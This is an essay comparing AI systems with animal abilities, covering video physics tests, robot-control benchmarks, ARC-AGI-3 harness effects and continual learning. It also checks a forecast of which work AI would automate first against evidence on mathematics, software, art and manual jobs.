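In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to three LLMs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, such as "turn 45 degrees, then go forward 10", then saw another picture. The models passed some tests in the two easiest levels but few in the others. The children did better at every level, and the models never did better than the ten best competition programs, which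 had trained in the arena. Showing the models a worked example made little difference overall.

But the controls could account for much of the gap. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could turn right past the food without noticing. The body also turned in steps of 6 degrees, so even the best available aim could be off by 3 degrees. Over a distance of 35 units, that becomes a miss of

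35 × tan 3° ≈ 1.8 units

or nearly twice the width of the body. A child could correct this on the way, but a model had to wait until its script had finished, and it could use only 30 scripts per test. The children could also learn from one test to the next, while the models started afresh each time. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that in some tests, controlling the body may have been harder than the reasoning.

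Developers have replaced all three models several times since, so their scores are out of date. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, and the newer comparisons use videos, games and robots instead.

### Hidden objects and impossible events

Babies look longer at events that shouldn't happen, such as a toy going behind a screen and being gone when the screen is lifted. Researchers test video models in a similar way. The model predicts what will come next, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the video shows. A model that has learned object permanence should make a bigger error when the toy is gone than when it is still there.

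In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested Meta's V-JEPA model on pairs of simple videos, one of which showed something impossible. The model picked out the impossible one 98 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. V-JEPA learns by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of videos, rather than every pixel. Models that predicted pixels scored close to chance, as did LLMs that answered questions about the videos.

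The result supports LeCun's view that machines will need to learn from something like an animal's experience of the world, because text leaves out too much of it. He backs this up with a comparison of how much data children and LLMs receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

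That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. One objection is that each moment of vision looks much like the next, so a byte of visual data carries far less new information than a byte of text. Children who are born blind also learn how objects behave. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can only learn to predict things that follow a pattern.

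V-JEPA's high score didn't carry over to harder videos. In June 2025, researchers at Meta released a test with more complicated scenes, and most models did little better than chance, while people were almost always right. Programs that generate videos also had trouble in a test from early 2025, where they had to continue films of real physical experiments. The best scored about 30 on a scale where 100 meant being as accurate as a second film of the same experiment. The most realistic-looking videos weren't the most accurate.

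These scores are more than a year old, and video models have improved quickly. In September 2025, Google researchers reported that Veo 3, a video generator, could solve simple mazes without being trained on them. The 2025 results are still a reason to be cautious about high scores on simple scenes, which may reflect shortcuts like those image classifiers use.

### From self-driving cars to a robot in a warehouse

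Darwiche argued in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) that neural networks, though by then good at recognising images and speech, had barely reached the level of many animals. Dogs react to human speech and grey parrots imitate it, and he wrote that cats navigate far better than any self-driving car.

Darwiche thought these successes were better evidence about the tasks than about the machines. A neural network fits a function to data, much as one draws a curve through points on a graph, but its inputs may be pixels and its output a word such as "dog". If that is enough to recognise a dog, recognising dogs doesn't require reasoning or an explicit model of the world. He also thought people had lowered their standards. Early researchers compared translation programs with a perfect translation, while someone reading a foreign web page is happy with anything better than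 no translation.

When Darwiche made this argument, someone objected that no animal plays Go. He replied that AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best players, combined neural networks with older methods such as searching through possible moves. That reply wouldn't work against today's LLMs, which are also neural networks but write programs and prove theorems without a separate search program. His general claim is therefore out of date, although some of his examples hold up better.

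Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since 2017. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a driver by January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though Waymo has an interest in the result.

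Waymo's cars still rely on detailed maps and on staff who can advise them remotely. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road, partly because they sent staff so many requests for confirmation. A cat finds its way without a premade map or remote help. But it can't read road signs, so driving is a better test of whether a machine can do a job than of whether it can navigate like an animal.

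LLMs can also find their way around a room. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), they control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task, from which it can keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then does the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine models got full marks for walking the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the models had to choose a route but not work out how to walk it.

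### Hands, dishes and laundry

The same models did much worse when the robot had to pick something up. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine. They could put a box on a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms, without closing its fingers. In an extra test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

In Robots' Last Exam, another test from November 2026, models must complete whole jobs chosen from O\*NET, in places such as a café, a shop and a laboratory. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a report in Vietnamese, describes two versions. In one, the model controls free-floating grippers and a camera it can move anywhere. In the other, it controls a simulated robot with two arms that have the usual limits on how they bend.

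| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Walk through a warehouse | Full marks for all nine models |
| Artificial Analysis | Put dishes in a dishwasher | 5 dishes placed in 90 trials by all models |
| Artificial Analysis | Load a washing machine | Nothing loaded |
| Robots' Last Exam | Do short, separate tasks | 46 of 80 for the best model |
| Robots' Last Exam | Do a whole job with floating grippers | 5 of 16 for the best model |
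| Robots' Last Exam | Do a whole job with a robot body | 0 of 16 for every model |

Controlling a body clearly made the jobs harder, since the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, went from five completed jobs to none. But it had already failed 11 of the 16 with floating grippers, so the body wasn't its only problem. Small errors also add up over a long job. The model completed 57.5 percent of the short tasks. If a job consisted of five such tasks and the failures were independent, its chance of finishing would be

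0.575⁵ ≈ 6%

or about one job in 16.

Some AI failures resemble the gaps in understanding affordances and causes that psychologists study in animals. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model must already have known what pot handles are for, since such facts are common in its training text, but it didn't use that knowledge until the testers reminded it.

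In that contest, four LLMs beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to the best specialised program at tasks that involve handling objects, such as opening doors and pouring. The contest used slightly older models, and newer ones have done better elsewhere. By late November, LLMs held the top two places in the ranking of robot policies (programs that turn what a robot sees into movements) in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

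Playground also measures the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time. This share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. On precision tasks, the best policy's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year of no measurable progress.

Such multiples can sound more dramatic than they are. Playground's main score is the odds that a policy will beat π0, an older robot model, and the leader's odds rose about ninefold in three months, to 104 to 1. They must therefore have been about 11 to 1 before. Turning odds into a chance of winning gives

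11 / (11 + 1) ≈ 92% and 104 / (104 + 1) ≈ 99%

The new leader fails far less often than the previous one, which already won most of the time. Playground, which also sells evaluations to robot developers, says that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

How a model controls the robot also makes a large difference. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which researchers asked Astra, OpenAI's strongest line of models, to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The researchers then gave it controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With these controls, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model could evidently do more than its results with the original controls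 showed.

Robots also improve with more data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its cleaning robot did better in unfamiliar homes as its training data covered more places. With about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a robot trained in the test home. AI can now help collect such data. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes a system called ENPIRE, in which AI agents write training programs for robots, try them on real machines and keep the changes that raise the success rate. If this continues to work, the shortage of data on touch and movement may not last.

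Even so, employers need more than a single success. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that building a robot that does a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than building one that does it once, especially in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000).

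In 2023, Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including LeCun, proposed a tougher standard, the embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal would have to match the behaviour of a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump from tree to tree. The test adapts the original Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. They reason that human intelligence evolved on top of the sensorimotor skill we share with other animals, so AI researchers should build that skill first.

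No machine has come close to passing as a beaver. Fetching a ball is a simpler task, and Anthropic tests how well its models can program a robot dog to do it. *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (Backlist, 2026) reproduces the results from June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot about 20 times faster than the best human team had a year earlier with help from an older Claude, but the robot still didn't fetch the ball.

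But a robot that handled dishes well and had none of a squirrel's other abilities would still be useful to an employer. The embodied Turing test therefore sets a higher standard than most physical work requires, though it is a good measure of how well engineers understand animals.

### Exploring an unfamiliar game

An animal in a new place has to find out what is there and what its actions do before it can get what it wants. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the organisation ARC Prize, tests a simple version of this ability with puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

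To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it uses. That is why the average human tester scored only 48 percent on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate, although people can solve every game.

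When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two much higher scores from September, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize ran the same model with a different harness each time. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
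|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness also kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

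The choice of harness raises the same issue as the dogs and the container. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the 99.9 percent score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

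TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still an eightfold rise in a few months. The company behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's harness, up from an official 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the harness having a large effect on scores.

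With OpenAI's memory features and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

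So AI no longer needs vastly more experience than a person to learn new tasks like these, contrary to a common claim. Using only the pictures on the screen, GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the game in which Claude got stuck in 2025.

The games are much simpler than the world an animal explores. The same action always has the same effect, each level has a definite goal, and nothing slips or breaks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, calls Astra impressive but says the key question is how robust its models of the games are. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

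Nobody seems to have published a higher score on the standard harness since September, although IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released a newer Astra on 17 November. The score with the memory features leaves almost no room for improvement.

### Learning that lasts

Astra's notes on a game don't change its weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think this is a fundamental flaw. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview about their new company Oak Lab, Sutton says nobody should expect expertise from something that no longer learns.

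Their main reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any mind or machine in it. Whatever a system knows is therefore only an approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to do it by watching their feet instead of relying on the sense they had used for 20 years.

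Developers could let a model update its weights after every conversation, but training on one new example tends to damage what the network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable", and part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size. When a network learns from an example, weight number *i* changes by

change = −*a*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ measures how much that weight contributed to the error and *a*ᵢ is its step size. Suppose *g* is 2 for two weights, one of which stores an old skill. If both have a step size of 0.1, both move by 0.2, and the old skill may suffer. If the weight that stores the skill has a step size of 0.001, it moves by only 0.002. The difficult part is finding the right step size for every weight, which Sutton and Javed want the network to learn for itself.

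Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and his colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one set of experiments, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. The researchers prevented much of this loss by regularly replacing little-used parts of the network with new, random ones.

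These experiments show that the problem is real and has partial solutions, but the networks were tiny compared with an LLM. Javed says developers couldn't just apply the new methods to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch. He accepts that some products already learn during use. The coding tool Cursor, for example, updates its code-completion model with data from many users at once, but he objects that this doesn't let one person teach the model something specific.

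Sutton and Javed may underrate what a system can do without changing its weights. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample to Sutton's claim that no AI has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. MuZero did so in 2019, when it learned to play Go and video games without anyone giving it the rules. Astra seems to do something similar in ARC-AGI-3. Javed's claim is narrower because it requires the system to invent the abstractions it plans with. Astra's shorthand may even meet that standard, though the shorthand lasts only as long as the game.

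Notes can record much of what a worker learns. A night nurse who has never met a patient can learn from the day nurse's notes which medicine upsets his stomach. Robots also benefit from a record of their own actions. In the contest with the cooking pot, Astra had to put a block in a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four when it had a record of its actions, and in only two when it didn't. Both times it failed, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same movement.

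It is harder to write down how firmly to hold a wet glass. Some of this knowledge can be stored in code, and the models in Artificial Analysis' test were allowed to keep theirs, but none could load the washing machine after five practice runs per task. Continual learning may therefore matter more for physical skill than for office work, where written records can replace more of it.

Sutton still thinks highly of squirrels, which he says can get into any bird feeder despite the obstacles people put in the way. He now gives language a little more credit. In 2025 he called it a small veneer, and in the new interview he says fluent language is perhaps 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence, but he bases neither description on a measurement.

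The last column of the table is a judgement of how confident we can be that the best AI systems match animals at each capability.

| Capability | Animal evidence | Best current AI result | Confidence that AI matches animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Apes follow objects that move while hidden | V-JEPA picked out 98% of impossible events in simple videos in 2025 | Medium for simple scenes, low for cluttered ones |
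| Intuitive physics | Crows choose sinking objects over floating ones | Most models were near chance on harder videos in 2025 | Low, but the evidence is old |
| Affordances | Capuchins choose heavy stones for cracking nuts | An LLM lifted a pot properly only after a hint | Low |
| Navigation | Bats take shortcuts to distant trees | Driverless taxis work in mapped cities, and nine LLMs crossed a simulated warehouse | High in mapped places, medium elsewhere |
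| Dexterous handling | Capuchins and crows use tools | The best robot policy reliably completes 43% of tasks on five benchmarks | Low, but rising quickly |
| Learning an unfamiliar environment | Rats learn new mazes | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | High for simple games, low for the physical world |
| Continual learning | Jays stop looking for larvae after learning that they go bad | LLM agents reuse their notes and code, but their weights stay fixed | Medium for facts and procedures, low for physical skills |

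## Has AI taken up work in the order that the comparison with animals predicts?

In December 2024 Erdil used his evolutionary account to forecast which work AI would take up first. He named the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take up the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later because it needs more dexterity. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this later group because he didn't think working in person was enough to protect a job.

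He predicted an order but gave no dates. There is now enough evidence to check part of that order. But "automated" can mean that AI does well in tests, that firms use it, or that people lose their jobs to it, and these don't always happen together.

### Mathematics and AI research

AI progressed faster in mathematics than Erdil expected. In a March 2025 podcast with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he said he had once thought AI would need about twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it that July. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter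 is weak evidence for such a major claim, and people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

AI research is less automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

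METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimate how much it helps, or something limits how much of their extra output becomes progress. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

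AI also gets less competitive with people as research problems get harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Each 1 percent gain had taken people roughly $2,500 worth of working time. The two best AI models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and no model matched people on budgets above $3,300. METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of the human work is very uncertain.

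### Software engineering

Programmers use AI heavily, but writing code is only part of their job. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of software work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and answering for it. If AI made the coding ten times faster and changed nothing else, a project would take

2/3 + (1/3) / 10 = 0.7

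of its former time, so engineers would finish about 1.4 times as many projects. Narayanan thinks the other parts may even be growing, which would reduce the gain.

The effect on jobs shows up mainly among beginners. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers fell by 13 percent in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development (cited in Schaal, 2025, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*). Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement. Another study cited by Schaal found that firms adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent. Narayanan says that in every case he and his co-author examined, companies that blamed layoffs on AI were under financial pressure. The hiring study and Narayanan could both be right, since a firm can hire fewer beginners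 without laying anyone off because of AI.

### Songs, novels and a shop that lost money

Among the arts, AI has gone furthest in music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, a third of all new uploads. In a survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people couldn't tell which songs were AI in a blind test of two AI songs and one human one. But fully AI-generated songs made up only about half a percent of listening that year. AI has done worse at novels. In late 2026 Zvi wrote of AI writing that the models "remain remarkably bad at it".

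Erdil expected that AI would make managers more productive but that people would keep the jobs, partly for legal and social reasons. There is little evidence to test this. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to staff who asked. Running an office shop is also very different from leading a large company. In an older experiment that Schaal describes, Kenyan entrepreneurs were given a GPT-4 adviser. The stronger entrepreneurs did better with it and the weaker ones did worse, which suggests that a manager needs good judgement to benefit from the advice.

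### Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons

The robots that failed to load a washing machine are not close to replacing plumbers. Robots have made more progress in surgery. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help, succeeding every time. However, the organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or the movement caused by breathing.

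| Work | Performance in tests | Use by firms and the public | Effect on jobs | Forecast so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very strong | Growing in research | No clear evidence | Right |
| AI research | Strong on some tasks, weak on others | Heavy at AI companies | OpenAI still hires researchers | Partly right |
| Software engineering | Very strong on checkable tasks | Heavy | Fewer openings for beginners | Right about coding |
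| Art | Strong for songs, weak for novels | Many uploads, few listeners | Little evidence | Mixed |
| Senior management | Poor at running a shop in 2025 | Mostly advice | No clear evidence | Too early to say |
| Trades and surgery | Weak, with a few successes | Experimental for full automation | No clear evidence | Right |

The forecast did fairly well, but much of it was easy to get right. In December 2024, chatbots already wrote useful code and no robot could repair a boiler. The risky predictions were about management and the arts, where its record is weakest.

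### Is pursuing a goal an old skill?

In the podcast, Erdil also discussed what he calls agency, the ability to make a plan, carry it out and change it when circumstances change. Nearly everyone can do this to some extent, so by his rule about differences between people, it should be hard to build.

One of his examples was a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who writes about the weaknesses of LLMs. Ten files lie in a folder, and a password worth $3 is in one of them. Opening a file costs $1. A player who searches until the password turns up will open on average

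(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 files

and lose $2.50, so the sensible choice is not to play. The LLMs usually started opening files anyway. They could do far harder arithmetic, but didn't think to do it before they acted.

The best-known measure of whether AI can carry out long pieces of work is METR's task horizon. To calculate it, METR fits a curve that relates a model's success to the time skilled people needed for the same tasks, which are mostly in software. In simplified form, for a task that takes people *t* hours,

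success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵇ)

*H* is the 50 percent horizon, because setting *t* equal to *H* gives one half. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour ones.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
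| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

The first four values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last value and a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing press reporting by The Information for both.

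The highest values are very uncertain. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for it, and by early 2026 it was running out. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR, where she now works, had often guessed how long people would need for them. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so the interval covers

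3.6 × 131 ≈ 470 days

or nearly 16 months of progress.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models complete more of the tasks in a suite. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed older models' horizons less. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR came to treat any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This should help, but many of the human times for the longest tasks are still estimates.

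### Nine minutes or nine hours

Horizons look much shorter when the tasks come from real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that Google and OpenAI published in 2026 about their own AI research. He calculated that agents complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

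Some of this difference arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem. A specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Even if the full factor of ten applies, the benchmark still overstates AI's ability by a factor of three. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so his figure of 16 minutes is partly his own estimate.

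Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score every task automatically, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have severe consequences.

A fox hunting a rabbit faces the opposite conditions. The rabbit reacts, the fox has limited energy, and one mistake can end the hunt. METR's tasks therefore leave out much of what natural selection would have shaped in an animal's pursuit of goals. A long time horizon on them shows that AI can keep to a goal through many steps, but it can't refute Erdil's claim that the ability to pursue goals as animals do is hard to build.

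Elapsed time is a poor measure of the animal skill too. An Arctic tern's flight from one end of the Earth to the other takes weeks, but the bird may need only a few inborn rules to stay on course. A jackdaw that spends ten minutes getting a sandwich out of a closed bag may have to change its plan more often. METR's horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, and an AI may finish it in a fraction of that time.

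### How much work depends on hands and bodies?

If robots stay poor at handling things, the economic effect of AI depends on how many jobs require manual work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average wages for 22 broad groups of occupations. The first four rows of the table combine its figures for May 2023, which cover 152 million employees, and each row includes the ones above it. The last row is a 2020 estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman.

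| Work counted as physical | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Building, repair, manufacturing and farm work | 14% | 12% |
| Also driving, moving goods, cleaning and food service | 35% | 24% |
| Also care assistants, personal services, police and fire crews | 44% | 30% |
| Also nurses, surgeons and other health professionals | 50% | 40% |
| All jobs that people can't do entirely from home | 63% | 54% |

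The share of jobs that count as physical ranges from a seventh to well over half. Physical jobs pay less on average, so their share of wages is always lower than their share of jobs. The third row is a reasonable middle estimate, because a home care aide has to lift and wash people, while many health professionals spend much of the day on diagnosis and records.

These groups are crude. The fourth row counts a nurse's paperwork as physical work, but a shop assistant who stacks shelves isn't counted until the last row. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and most farms, so it understates the physical share. And a job that is mostly talking or writing can still depend on one step that needs hands, in which case Kremer's multiplication applies to it too.

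### What else could explain the order?

Erdil based his predictions on training data as well as evolution. He expected AI to do well wherever developers could train it on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. Software engineering has many such examples on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody has recorded plumbers' hand movements on a similar scale. The two explanations therefore lead to the same prediction for most jobs, which makes it hard to tell which one accounts for the order in which AI has taken up work.

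Schaal tried to score four factors separately by having three LLMs rate 19,000 tasks from O\*NET on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how large an advantage the human brain has. The average of the four ratings ranks management, technical and scientific jobs highest and maintenance, farming and construction lowest. This ranking is close to Erdil's list but doesn't confirm it, because Schaal built the index on Erdil's theory and no rating measures what AI has done. The instructions to the LLMs even gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data.

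A rival explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a program that passes its tests or a proof that Lean accepts, and repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to judge the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check. Together with Naam's 16 minutes, this would mean that horizons within one profession range from minutes to decades. Easy checking may not be the only cause, since such projects also tend to split into pieces that workers could do without knowing the whole project.

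The evolutionary and checkability explanations make opposite predictions about judging philosophical arguments. People have done this only recently in evolutionary terms, and some are far better at it than others, so on Erdil's account AI should learn it early. If checkability matters more, AI should learn it late, because no computer can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring such arguments in METR's November tests. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. These results support the checkability explanation. The poor quality of AI novels also supports it, and counts against the data explanation, because developers have had millions of books to train on.

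Walking is the opposite case, a very old skill that nearly everyone has but that is easy to check, because a simulator can detect a fall. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained in simulation had hiked up a Swiss mountain in about the time recommended for people. But checkability doesn't explain everything, because the models failed at the laundry task even though a computer can tell whether laundry is in the machine.

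| Task | Evolution predicts | Data predicts | Checkability predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | Early | Early | Early | Early |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Early | Early | Late | Below people |
| Writing a good novel | Early | Early | Late | Still poor |
| Walking on rough ground | Late | Late | Early | Robots can do it |
| Loading a simulated washing machine | Late | Late | Early | Not yet |

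OpenAI's data contain another exception. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69 percent for communication tasks, which are hard to check automatically, compared with 43 percent for building research infrastructure. However, the communication tasks may have been easier.

Learning by trial and error requires inexpensive attempts as well as results that are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a pipe leaks, but a robot learning plumbing this way would cause many floods before it became competent. Simulators can provide inexpensive attempts, but they do this better for walking than for work with wet pipes and rusted bolts.

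Hardware costs and regulation explain less of the order. A simulated robot needs no expensive parts, yet the models couldn't use one to load a washing machine. Nobody needs a licence to fold laundry at home, so the law doesn't keep robots from doing it. Regulation matters more for surgery, where hospitals would need approval even for a robot that operated perfectly.

### Thirty-five years or fifteen

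Erdil and Barnett disagreed more about how soon developers would supply what AI lacked than about what it lacked. Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil gave about 30 years for AI that could do any job that people could in principle do remotely. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, he had answered a slightly different version of that question with 40 years, Cotra with 13, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with 4.

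Barnett argued that AI had gained whole areas of ability one after another, with games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics soon after. If only three or four areas were left, AI would gain them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that training computation couldn't keep growing as fast as it had over that decade. He also expected more gaps to appear, because each advance had exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed while AI was worse at everything.

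Barnett and Erdil both saw that models failed to use knowledge they had. Barnett had watched an AI agent get stuck in a loop on a web page when a chatbot could have told it which button to press. He thought the most important missing ability was staying coherent over long tasks, and that developers might solve this within a few years. Erdil saw no trend in agency to extrapolate, so he relied instead on evolution as a guide to its difficulty, which made his timeline longer.

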